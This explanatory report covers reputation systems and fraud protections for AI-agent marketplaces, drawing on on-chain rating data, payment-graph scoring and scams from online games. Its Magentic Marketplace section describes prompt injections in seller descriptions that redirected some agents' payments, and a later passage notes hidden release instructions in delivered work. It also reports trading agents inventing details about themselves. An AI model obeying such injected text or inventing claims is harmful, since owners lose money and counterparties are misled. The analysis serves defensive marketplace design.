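| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
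| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An average score is trustworthy only if its ratings measure the same thing, no small group of reviewers can move it at will, the reviewers are real customers, and faking ratings costs more than it earns. Xiong and colleagues found that the registry met none of these conditions.

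Each rating is a number with a free-form tag, and the registry sets no scale for any tag. Under "reachable", most reviewers on Ethereum entered 0 or 1, but others entered scores as high as 65. Under "revenues", the numbers on Base went up to almost 5,000. Averages across such tags are therefore meaningless. Even where reviewers share a scale, the scores may still be uninformative. Many scores on Ethereum are exactly 100, which fits Koster's observation that when rating takes little effort, scores drift to the maximum and anything less looks like a complaint.

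A single reviewer can also move a plain average anywhere. With n ratings so far, the rating that produces a chosen target is:

required rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Software that reads the registry can limit ratings to 0–100, but this hardly helps because most agents have so few ratings. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one rating of 100 to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one such rating was enough to reach 90.

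At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent USDC by the method that standard x402 payments use. The median agent there had received only 70 cents through x402, but that was 259 times the cost of posting a rating, so faking ratings was worthwhile.

Software that asks the ERC-8004 registry for a summary has to name the reviewers to include, because the standard's designers did not intend anyone to rely on a plain average. They expected outside services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found no such services in place.

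### How the study flagged reviewers

Every wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent that currency to each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded the sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source and flagged these groups as possibly coordinated. They did not count smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, as sources.

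Like any test of common funding, this one can wrongly flag strangers who use the same exchange, customers of a platform that pays new users' fees, or an honest testing service with several wallets. It can also miss a farm that funds each wallet separately. Nobody can calculate the method's error rate without a confirmed list of fake reviewers.

The largest groups rated many agents, giving the same few scores with the same tags, which makes coordination more likely. But this looks more like automated scoring than sellers praising themselves. Among agents that still had some ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The evidence that most ratings do not come from independent customers is therefore stronger than the evidence of fraud.

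An operator that wants to use the registry can compute its own scores from it. It should:

- fix a scale for each tag and discard ratings outside it
- use the median instead of the average
- count each reviewer once per agent, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times
- count wallets with a common source of funds as one reviewer, or at least cap their combined weight
- ignore ratings without a matching payment.

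A seller can get around the last rule by paying itself from another wallet, losing only the network fee. A marketplace that charges a commission can make these fake sales expensive by weighting each rating by the value of the sale. At a 5% commission, a seller who fakes $1,000 of sales pays $50.

### How Anduin scores a seller

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the issuer of USDC, designed Anduin so that faking a good score requires paying other people's businesses. Anduin uses only payment records, not reviews. In the comments on Koster's post, Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first multi-user dungeon, suggested a similar system that would show each player mainly the ratings of people who had rated others the way that player had. The Sims Mafia's red marks would then have appeared only to players who shared the gang's opinions.

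Anduin compares payments instead of opinions:

1. List the sellers that the buyer has already paid.
2. Find other buyers who have paid any of those sellers.
3. List the other sellers that those buyers have paid. These are the candidates.
4. Score each candidate by the amount of money that connects it to the buyer.

Suppose the buyer has paid a translation service $4. Ann has paid $8 each to the translation service and a code scanner, and Ben has paid $1 to each. Each payment acts as a pipe that can carry one unit of water per dollar. The scanner's score is the most water that can flow from the buyer through the translation service, then through Ann or Ben, to the scanner. Ramji and colleagues tried three versions of this calculation.

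| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | Ann's and Ben's routes share the buyer's pipe, which carries 4 | 4 |
| Summed flow | Each route gets its own copy of the buyer's pipe, so Ann's carries 4 and Ben's carries 1 | 5 |
| Amplified flow | Two customers connect the services, so the buyer's pipe doubles to 8, and the routes share it | 8 |

Maximum flow is safe because no candidate can score more than the buyer has spent, but it left 78% of buyers with ties between candidates. Amplified flow gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance to faking.

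Suppose the scanner is a fraud with no real customers. Its owner can open a thousand wallets and have them pay the scanner any amount, because the money comes back. But those wallets count only if they have also paid the translation service, and the owner doesn't recover that money. To reach a score of 8, the owner has to spend at least $8 there, whether through two wallets or a thousand. Ramji and colleagues proved that this limit holds for all three versions, given their assumptions about the attacker.

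### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They calculated scores from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which new seller each buyer paid next. They could test the scores on only 813 buyers, those whose first new seller in the following 30 days already had at least two customers.

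The 813 had an average of 381 candidates each, so a random guess would rarely have put the right one first. The table compares amplified flow with two simpler rankings. One ranks candidates by how many of the buyers found in step 2 have paid them, and the other ranks them by usage across the whole market.

| Ranking | Buyer's next seller in first place | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top ten |
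|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |
| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |

Anduin's advantage is therefore that it is more expensive to attack. With a different weighting of payments, its accuracy rose to 23.6%, still about the same as the simple count's, but capturing first place cost 23 times as much. Overall usage was expensive to fake for first place, where an attacker had to overtake one hugely popular seller, but much cheaper to fake for the next few places.

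The $8,259 comes to about $10 per buyer, a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent. An attacker could also target only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Taking first place on that buyer's list cost $291, so one false sale of $500 would more than repay the attacker. If the buyer's agent chooses from the top ten instead of always taking the first, the attacker needs only a place in the top ten, which costs even less.

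The accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts what buyers do next, not how good the sellers are. A mediocre service that everyone uses would score well. Some of the buyers may also share an owner. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues found that many x402 payments on Base moved within clusters of linked wallets. If a fleet of agents all buy from the same list of sellers, Anduin can predict one agent's next purchase from the others' purchases, regardless of the sellers' quality.

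### When a dishonest seller has served honest buyers

The proof of Anduin's security assumes that a dishonest seller has never served an honest buyer, but many dishonest sellers have. Suppose the scanner did good work for Ann and Ben and now returns blank reports. Its score stays at 8 until their payments are more than 90 days old, and its owner made money while earning that score. Payments from new victims add to the score, because Anduin treats them like any other payments.

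The problem is worse if the attacker owns a seller that the buyer already uses. Suppose the scanner's owner also owns the translation service. Two new wallets can each pay $4 to the translation service and $4 to the scanner, and the owner gets all the money back. The scanner's score is 8 again, but the attack costs only four network fees, or about seven cents in total at the average fee Ramji and colleagues use. They exclude this case by assuming the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing sellers. An attacker could break that assumption by honestly running one useful service that the buyer uses.

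They also count everything an attacker pays honest sellers as a loss, although an owner who needs $8,000 of translation anyway could spread the orders over many wallets and get much of the reputation at no extra cost.

An operator can reduce some of these weaknesses. It can leave refunded and disputed payments out of the calculation, so that complaints lower a score. It can also use a shorter payment history, so that a seller that turns dishonest loses its old credit sooner. With 30 days of payments instead of 90, the buyer's next seller ranked first slightly more often, in 24.7% of cases. The operator should count sellers with a common owner as one, where it can identify them.

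Newcomers are a separate problem, which a commenter had already raised against Bartle's idea. Swindlers target new players, who have no history to compare with anyone else's. In Anduin, a new buyer gets no scores at all, and a new seller has none until it shares a customer with someone. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers, but someone would have to decide which sellers to approve.

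The marketplace could send new sellers a small share of cheap orders and cover any failures itself. If it handles 100,000 one-cent orders a day and sends 2% of them to sellers without a score, the trial costs at most $20 a day, no matter how many fake sellers sign up.

### AgentValve's cap on payments at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system that limits how much a buyer can lose by choosing badly, which a ranking does not do. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to certain other agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity leads from the buyer to the seller.

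Suppose two honest agents have each extended $10 of trust to agents that one cheat controls. The cheat can create thousands of identities and have them extend $1,000 of trust to each other, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of the two $10 links. The honest agents therefore have at most $20 at risk.

For a $5 purchase, the system pays the seller directly and reserves $5 of trust on each link in the chain. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

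- Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller.
- Neutral feedback releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved $5 from every link in the chain.

If the buyer sends no feedback before a deadline, the system treats the missing feedback as neutral. The protection therefore depends on buyers' agents noticing bad work. If they don't, the seller can use the same trust to cheat again.

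People can also use negative feedback as a weapon, as players did with the red marks in The Sims Online. A hostile buyer could complain about good work to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes this expensive by limiting the length of each chain and by giving buyers trust only for purchases they have paid for and praised. With a limit of four links, an attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays to honest sellers.

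AgentValve also lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee to get trust equal to the fee from a designated trusted agent. A seller who pays $5 and then cheats buyers out of $5 has gained nothing. The marketplace has to choose these trusted agents well, since Zhang and colleagues assume they are all honest.

Like Anduin, AgentValve is vulnerable to a seller who behaves well at first. After five honest sales of $100 to the same buyer, the seller can exploit up to $500 of new trust, but with AgentValve the buyer can know this limit in advance. The cap held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, but Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype, not a working market. AgentValve also does not refund anyone who has been cheated.

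### Choosing a scheme by the amount at risk

Approving a common payment through AgentValve costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is several times the median x402 payment. A marketplace willing to spend 2% of a purchase on this check could use AgentValve for purchases of at least about $2 at the lower cost, or about $10 at the higher cost. Anduin adds no fee to a payment because the operator can calculate Anduin scores from existing records.

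| Amount at risk | Suitable scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 cents | A ranking like Anduin's, plus the buyer's own trial of the seller | A failed purchase costs no more than most checks would |
| 10 cents to $10 | The same ranking, plus reviews from paying customers, weighted by the value of the sale | Reviews add information about quality, and the commission makes fake sales costly |
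| $10 to about $300 | A cap like AgentValve's, with a ranking to choose among sellers | The fee is small compared with the possible loss |
| More than about $300 | Escrow or a verified seller, with ratings as supporting evidence | One theft could repay the cost of faking a reputation |

The $300 boundary is a rough guide based on the $291 it would have cost to take first place on the largest buyer's list. The operator should recalculate the boundary from its own payments.

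The amount at risk is what a buyer could lose before noticing a problem, which may be far more than the price of one purchase. Suppose an agent buys 50,000 one-cent scans a day from one seller. If its owner checks the results once a week, $3,500 is at risk, but having the agent test a sample of the results every hour reduces that to about $21.

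## Protecting traders from fraud

A seller with a good rating can still cheat on the next sale. An operator can also build protections into the sale itself, but each works against only some kinds of fraud. Which one to use depends on whether the victim is misled about the goods, the terms, the other party or a promise to pay later.

### What victims get wrong

In RuneScape, two players trade by placing items in a shared window and pressing accept. The game's *Trade scam warning* describes players who offered 4 million coins, then cut the offer to 400,000 just as the other person was about to accept. A second screen, which the RuneScape Classic Wiki dates to November 2001, showed the final offer, but some victims clicked through it without noticing the missing zero. The developers then added commas and colours to the amounts and spelled them out in words.

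A buyer can also receive the right goods after misreading the terms. In EVE Online, players can write contracts that others accept or decline as written. Zymurgist (2011), a community representative at CCP, admitted to buying a cruiser with two extra zeros in the price. The seller presumably delivered what the contract promised, so checking the delivery would not have revealed the problem.

Impersonators exploit the victim's trust in someone else. Blizzard's list of scams includes posing as another player to get into the shared bank of a guild, or player group. Steam Support warns that a request from a friend may come from a thief who has taken over the friend's account.

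Other scams promise victims money that never arrives. In one EVE scam, a player sold a set of rare items and also posted an order to buy the same set at a higher price. According to Engadget, a skill called Margin Trading let players post buy orders with as little as a quarter of the money up front. If the set cost 100 million ISK and the order offered 150 million, the scammer had to put up only 37.5 million and could leave their wallet empty. When a victim bought the set and tried to fill the order, the game canceled it for lack of funds. EVE Online's *Latest Jita Scam Explained* quotes a player who points out that traders could not check whether an order had enough money behind it.

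### Player-run banks

Ginko Financial, a "bank" in Second Life, took deposits in Linden dollars through virtual cash machines. *Ginko Wrapup* (Duranske, 2007), a lawyer's running account of the collapse, reports that Ginko paid 0.1% a day on ordinary deposits, which compounds to 44% a year, and offered 0.2% a day on 30-day notes, or 107% a year. Ginko had to earn these returns or pay them out of other people's deposits.

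In the summer of 2007, Linden Lab banned gambling in Second Life, and customers of the virtual bank Ginko rushed to withdraw their money. According to iTnews' *Banking crisis hits Second Life*, Ginko held over $700,000 for customers but could not meet $180,000 of withdrawals. It limited each depositor to 5,000 Linden dollars a day, or about $19. A commenter on Duranske's blog had met a depositor with 400,000 Linden dollars in the bank, who would have needed 80 days to withdraw it all.

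Ginko's owner, known only by an avatar's name, told Duranske that the bank had no liquid money left. Some deposits had gone into virtual investments that the owner could not sell for what they had cost, and some into the owner's own websites. The owner and staff had also each been drawing roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month in pay from deposits.

Ginko then converted the remaining deposits into bonds, which soon lost most of their value and ceased to exist in October. MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007) puts the total loss at perhaps $700,000. Two depositors it interviewed had lost $144 and $460. Linden Lab denied responsibility, and by December no government had acted on the depositors' complaints.

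In January 2008, Linden Lab announced that, from January 22, anyone offering interest or a direct return on investment through an object in Second Life would need proof of a government registration or a bank charter (Princeton CITP, *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*). In its *Policy regarding inworld banks*, the company explained that it was unwilling to regulate banks itself because that was complex work for governments. It also noted that a "deposit" at one of these banks was simply a transfer of money to another resident.

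The announcement set off a new run, and about a dozen institutions closed, according to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*. Many of them were probably insolvent already, but even an honest bank may be unable to repay everyone within a few weeks. An operator that finds such a business in its marketplace could stop new deposits, then have it repay all customers in equal proportion so that the first few to withdraw don't take everything. If customers are owed $700,000 and only $70,000 is left, each gets ten cents on the dollar.

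Phaser Inc., a deposit scheme in EVE Online, was a fraud from the start by its founders' own account. It promised 5% a week, enough to multiply an investment more than twelvefold in a year, and paid earlier investors with money from later ones. It closed in August 2011 after eight months, with 3,360 active accounts. According to Kotaku Australia, it had paid 345 billion ISK in returns and 453 billion in withdrawals, and the founders kept about 1.03 trillion, worth roughly $51,700. These amounts come from the founders, and EVE Online's *Ponzi Scheme a Success* quotes a player who wanted proof.

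Phaser's founders also said they had processed more than 15,000 payouts. Those payouts made Phaser look reliable, so a long record of paying on time is poor evidence that a business that takes deposits is sound.

An agent marketplace would face the same problem if a service offered interest on agents' idle balances, and Linden Lab's rule would work there too. Prepaid services carry a milder version of the risk. If an agent pays $120 for a year of code scans, the marketplace can hold the money and release $10 at the end of each month. If the seller disappears after three months, it keeps $30 for the work it did and the buyer gets $90 back.

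### Why EVE Online permits fraud

Most game companies forbid scams and may try to reverse them. EVE permits some scams, and its support staff told players that in those cases "there is nothing the Support Team can do for the victim", Kotaku reports. Laboratorium's *When Virtual Banks Fail* (2006) suggests that one benefit of this policy to the company is that players come to see EVE as exciting.

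CCP, the developer of EVE Online, does forbid some frauds. Players may not scam anyone in the star systems where newcomers start, pose as CCP, or misrepresent a character they are selling, according to Kotaku Australia. EVE Online's *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* also prohibits fake charities.

CCP banned another fraud in 2015 because it made players doubt the game itself. Scammers promised to double any ISK that a player sent them, and linked to web pages with partly invented records of past payments. Some records showed a payment to the victim that had supposedly failed because of a bug. Many victims contacted customer support to report the bug, according to CCP Falcon (2015), in *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API*.

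CCP permits fraud in EVE because it adds excitement, which is not why people use an agent marketplace. Laboratorium, discussing a player-run bank in EVE, suggested that investors' main difficulty in a fraud case would be the argument that they knew the bank was part of a game. That defense is weaker against someone who loses dollars on a code scan, because they were not playing a game.

CCP's exceptions are more useful to copy. An operator with few staff can leave many bad bargains alone and still act at once against forged receipts, fake support agents and schemes that target newcomers. CCP also changed parts of the game that scammers used. In 2009 it removed free-form contracts, a common tool for scams (Engadget, *WTB scammer tears*, 2009).

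### Confirmation, order books, escrow and collateral

RuneScape's second confirmation screen prevents a last-moment switch of items if the trader reads it. It does not help a trader who has misunderstood the deal, because they will confirm it under the same misunderstanding.

A central order book, such as SpaceMolt's exchange, ranks all offers for the same item by price. A cruiser with two extra zeros in its price would come last, whereas a contract shows a buyer one offer at a time. The game also guarantees that the item matches its name. But order books work only for interchangeable goods, such as an hour on a particular type of processor, and not for a market report written for one customer.

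An order book also needs escrow. Without it, buyers can place orders they can't pay for, as in the Margin Trading scam. From 10 March 2020, EVE required players to put up the full price of every new buy order, according to EVE Online's *Broker Relations* (2020). In the earlier example, the scammer would have had to lock up 150 million ISK, and a victim who delivered the set would have received that money. The announcement was mainly about bots and fair competition, and it came eight years after Engadget had described the scam. Existing partly funded orders stayed in place until somebody filled them or they expired, so some scam orders could outlast the change.

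A marketplace can use escrow to secure the buyer's payment and collateral to secure the seller's promise. EVE players who hire a hauler can require collateral, which they keep if the cargo does not arrive. The collateral has to cover what the hauler could gain by stealing. If the cargo is worth 100 million ISK and the collateral is 60 million, a hauler who steals it gains 40 million. Collateral suits deliveries better than loans, because a borrower who can lock up $1,000 in cash has no need to borrow $1,000.

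### Delays and reversals on Steam

Valve (2015) reported that hackers were taking over about 77,000 Steam accounts a month and trading away the owners' game items. The victims included experienced traders and professional players. Stolen items passed through several hands and usually ended up with an innocent buyer. Valve let that buyer keep the item and gave the victim a copy, although it knew extra copies made everyone else's items less valuable. It later stopped replacing stolen items, according to PC Gamer's *Further Steam security changes detailed*.

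In December 2015, Valve began holding items for up to three days before delivery unless the person trading them away had confirmed the trade on a phone. The limit was one day between people who had been friends on Steam for at least a year. The delay gave victims time to notice a theft before the thief could sell anything. Valve has since lengthened the holds, and Steam Support mentions up to 15 days for trades in the first week after someone sets up the phone app.

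Valve built its own phone app because an ordinary security code would not have protected traders whose computers had been hacked. A hacker who controls a computer can show the owner one trade and submit another, which the owner's code would then approve. Valve's app displays the actual contents of the trade on a device that the hacker probably does not control.

Steam introduced a different remedy for Counter-Strike 2 in July 2025. The recipient of an item can use it in the game immediately but cannot trade, alter or consume it for seven days, during which the previous owner can reverse the trade. PC Gamer's *Steam will let you reverse your last 7 days of CS2* explains that a reversal undoes all of the account's protected trades and bars the account from trading or using Steam's market for 30 days. Steam does not appear to ask for proof of theft, but these conditions discourage people from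 reversing a single trade because they regret it.

Much of the burden falls on honest traders. A reseller who has to wait a week each time can turn over their stock only about four times a month. Sites that pay cash for items also face a risk, because a player could sell a knife for $500, then reverse the trade and keep both the knife and the money. SellYourSkins, a business with an interest in the matter, says in its *New Steam Trade Protection Update* that the change made instant payouts very difficult. A site can protect itself by delaying payment for a week, but then honest sellers have to wait for their money.

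For most purchases by agents, the marketplace should delay the payment rather than the goods. A buyer cannot return a code scan after reading it, so reversing the trade would let the buyer keep the work for free.

### Magentic Marketplace

The main experiment on how agents cope with dishonest sellers comes from Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, most of them at Microsoft. In the larger version of their simulated market, 100 customers' agents dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some markets sold Mexican food and others sold contractors' services. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. An agent could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. Its score for a purchase was:

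utility = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of the items, and the fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. For items that cost $10 on average, a complete order at $9 scored 11, while the same order from a restaurant without the required parking scored −9.

All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. When three businesses made proposals, the first won 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor.

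Accepting the first offer does no harm when the others are equally good, but another test suggests that this habit can hurt customers. Customers did worse when their agents got 100 search results instead of three. Total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal. A fraudster could exploit this by answering first.

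Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by adding false claims or injected instructions to some businesses' descriptions. The false claims included fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. There were two sets of injected instructions. One told agents always to choose the business, and the stronger one invented an emergency and told them not to contact its competitors.

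| Model | Persuasion | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often redirected all payments |
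| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed payments to judge | Too few completed payments to judge |

Newer models have replaced those in the experiment, so the results do not show how often today's best agents would fall for these tricks. But the operator of an open marketplace cannot choose its customers' models, and some customers will use small or old ones to save money. The simulation's code is public, so the operator can rerun the tests with the models its customers use.

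The marketplace can reduce the advantage of answering first without changing any model. It could collect proposals for ten seconds, then deliver them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but they found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no preference for any particular position in a list of search results.

### Trials with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received a budget of $100. The agents then negotiated without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

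Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12, so these differences are large. But people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair.

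The trial involved no fraud, and colleagues who will meet at the handover have good reason to deal honestly. But the trial does suggest that an operator cannot rely on complaints to find out who is getting bad deals. The operator could compare what different owners pay for the same service and alert those who regularly pay far more.

Some of the agents also invented details about themselves. One explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. This caused no harm, but an agent that invents such details may also invent features of the product it is selling. The buyer's loss is the same whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so a marketplace's refund rules should not require proof of intent.

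Sellers' agents need protection too. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked an AI shopkeeper into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped those sales, however persuasive the employees were.

### Protections when the agent is misled

Asking an agent "Are you sure?" imitates RuneScape's second trade confirmation screen, but without the fresh look at the trade that makes the screen useful. Suppose a seller's false description misleads a model in 20% of purchases. If a second check had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both checks would fail in 4% of purchases. But the same model reading the same description will probably make the same mistake, so the rate may stay close to 20%. A second check can still catch random slips, such as a missed zero.

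A better check follows the design of Valve's phone app and keeps the seller's text out of the approval. The agent's owner sets the maximum price, the permitted sellers and the quantity in advance. Ordinary software then rejects any payment that falls outside those limits. The seller's description cannot change the limits, as long as the agent cannot edit them.

| Tool | What it does well | Main weakness with agents |
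|---|---|---|
| Second confirmation by the same model | Catches random slips | Repeats an error that the seller's text caused |
| Check by separate software | Blocks a wrong price, recipient or quantity | Cannot judge the quality of the work |
| Order book | Makes inflated prices obvious | Works only for interchangeable services |
| Escrow | Prevents unfunded orders and payment for missing goods | Somebody has to decide whether the work is acceptable |
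| Collateral | Covers broken promises up to the amount deposited | Ties up honest sellers' money |
| Delayed payment | Gives the owner time to discover a fraud | Fails if nobody checks the work before the release |
| Spending limit | Caps the loss from any fraud | Also stops large honest purchases |

A spending limit is the simplest protection to add and works against frauds nobody has thought of yet. It should cover the agent's total spending as well as its spending with each seller. With a limit of $2 per seller and no overall limit, a fraudster with fifty seller accounts could take $100. An overall daily limit of $20 would cap the day's loss at $20.

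How well escrow works depends heavily on who decides when to release the money. If a model decides, a dishonest seller can hide instructions to release the payment in the finished work. When the work is a program, the buyer and seller can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on tests it must pass. A market report has no such test, so a person may have to settle disputes about expensive reports. Blizzard similarly may reverse a scam involving an ordinary trade of items, but not one involving services.

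Buyers can also cheat by accepting good work and then claiming it was bad. A fixed deadline for complaints keeps sellers from waiting indefinitely. For cheap services, the marketplace can also refuse further refunds to owners who complain far more often than other customers of the same sellers.

### Who bears the loss

In EVE, the victim of a permitted scam bears the whole loss. Valve's early practice of copying stolen items spread the loss among everyone who owned similar ones. Its 2025 reversals put the loss on whoever holds the item when the victim notices, even if that person is an honest buyer who paid cash for it.

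When an agent spends ordinary money, whether its owner can recover a payment lost to fraud depends mostly on how the agent paid. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", but general payment rules still apply. In the United States, a credit-card holder can dispute a charge when the seller did not deliver the goods as agreed, so a merchant may have to repay a buyer whose agent it deceived. American rules also limit consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but a transfer generally counts as authorized if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. An owner who gave an agent access to a bank account may therefore be unable to recover a payment the agent made after a seller lied to it. It is less clear whether the owner could recover the money if an attacker took control of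 the agent through injected instructions.

British rules are more generous for bank transfers. Since October 2024, payment firms have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster tricks them into sending money within the country. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost. It is unsettled how the rule applies when a fraudster tricks an agent instead of its owner.

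None of these schemes protects an owner whose agent pays in stablecoins through x402. The owner bears the loss unless the seller refunds the payment or the marketplace has promised to cover it. A marketplace can estimate the cost of this cover from its own records. If fraud takes 0.5% of $100,000 in monthly trade and the marketplace refunds 80% of each loss, it needs $400 a month, or a fee of 0.4%. Because owners still bear a fifth of each loss, they have a reason to set sensible limits for their agents.

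But promising refunds also invites fraud. An owner with two accounts could sell itself a worthless report for $100, complain, and collect $80 from the marketplace while keeping the $100. The operator should hold the buyer's payment until the deadline for complaints and pay any refund from it first. It can limit cover from its own funds to buyers and sellers whose owners it has verified.

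## Detecting cartels and preventing price collapses

Buyers can overpay even when nobody lies to them. Suppose the price of a code scan rises from two cents to four. The sellers may have agreed to charge more, or one trader may have pushed the price up by buying scans from its own accounts. Or the sellers' agents may have undercut one another until only one seller was left, which could then charge what it liked. The price alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

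### The technetium cartel in EVE Online

In 2012, EVE Online players needed the mineral technetium to build any advanced ship or module, and they mined it from certain moons in lawless space. In late April, the player alliances that controlled about 90% of the supply formed a cartel called OTEC. According to EN24's *Moments in History* (2018), they agreed to sell less technetium, leave one another's moons alone and help defend them. On 8 May, members gathered a fleet of more than 700 players to protect one moon.

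A cartel makes money if the higher price more than makes up for the lost sales. Suppose its members sell 100 units at 10 ISK each, and each unit costs 2 ISK to extract. They earn 800 ISK. If they sell only 80 units and the price rises to 15 ISK, they earn 1,040 ISK. Each member could earn even more by secretly selling extra units at 15 ISK, so a cartel needs a way to discourage cheating. In OTEC, members who cheated risked losing the other members' protection.

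The members also increased demand for technetium by destroying other players' ships, since many replacements required it. EN24 reports that attacks on mining ships destroyed about 2 trillion ISK in value in two months, and that a weekend of attacks around the main trading hub destroyed another 540 billion.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2014), in *War Spikes in the Eve Online Universe*, described cornering markets and forging cartels as the whole point of the game. CCP changed the supply rather than punish the cartel. In July 2012, game designer CCP Fozzie announced in *Tech is fine l2p* a way to make platinum technite, an important material, without technetium. The new recipe made 20 units from 100 units of cobalt and 10 of platinum. The ordinary recipe made the same amount from 10 units of technetium and 10 of platinum.

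Ten units of cobalt could therefore replace one of technetium. If one unit of technetium cost much more than ten of cobalt, manufacturers would switch. CCP expected the new recipe to go unused most of the time, because the option to switch would be enough to limit technetium's price. The cartel could still charge just below that limit.

A growing dispute between two members also weakened OTEC. In 2013, an expansion redistributed the moons' resources. By August, the player george harries (2013) had noticed in *Technetium and Nanotransistors* that material prices had fallen significantly. Nobody can say how much the new recipe, the dispute and the redistribution each contributed.

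### Faction-warfare rewards in EVE Online

Five EVE players made a fortune in 2012 without controlling the supply of any item. An update had started awarding loyalty points to players in faction warfare, a conflict between the game's computer-run empires, for destroying enemy ships. The points were proportional to the value of the ship and its cargo, and players could exchange them for goods to sell. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the game valued each item at the average of its past sale prices.

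The five players put accounts on both sides and destroyed their own ships. At first they relied on a bug that also gave points for cargo that survived. After CCP fixed the bug, they bought a rarely traded item from themselves at inflated prices, according to *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* by Aryth (2012), one of the five.

Suppose an item normally costs 10,000 ISK and has sold ten times in the 90 days that count towards the average. A player then buys ten from their own second account at 100 million ISK each. The average rises to about 50 million ISK, although the player has paid only trading fees. At one point per 10,000 ISK, destroying the item now earns about 5,000 points instead of one.

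In an early version of the scheme, each loyalty point cost the group 1,390 ISK, and they could sell a point's worth of goods for about 1.5 times what it had cost them. By the end, each point cost them 81 ISK. Engadget reported total gains of 5 trillion ISK, and Game Informer's *Eve Players Loot New In-Game System For Unheard-of Wealth, Troll Everyone* (2012) put them at $175,000 worth of game time. CCP told Prima Games that it had not verified the 5 trillion figure.

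The scheme ended after about two weeks, when the players reported it. CCP corrected some average prices by hand (CCP Navigator, 2012, *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*) and then changed the system. CCP removed the players' gains but returned the ISK they had invested, and it left their accounts in good standing because they had come forward. In its announcement, CCP offered nothing to traders who had lost money when the group flooded the market with implants.

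An agent marketplace would have the same weakness if it used average prices to set refunds, rewards or collateral values. Using the median instead would not be enough for a rarely traded service, because if there were only ten real sales, eleven false ones could determine the median. The operator should also ignore sales between accounts with a common owner and require a minimum number of independent buyers before relying on a price.

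### Price manipulation on RuneScape's Grand Exchange

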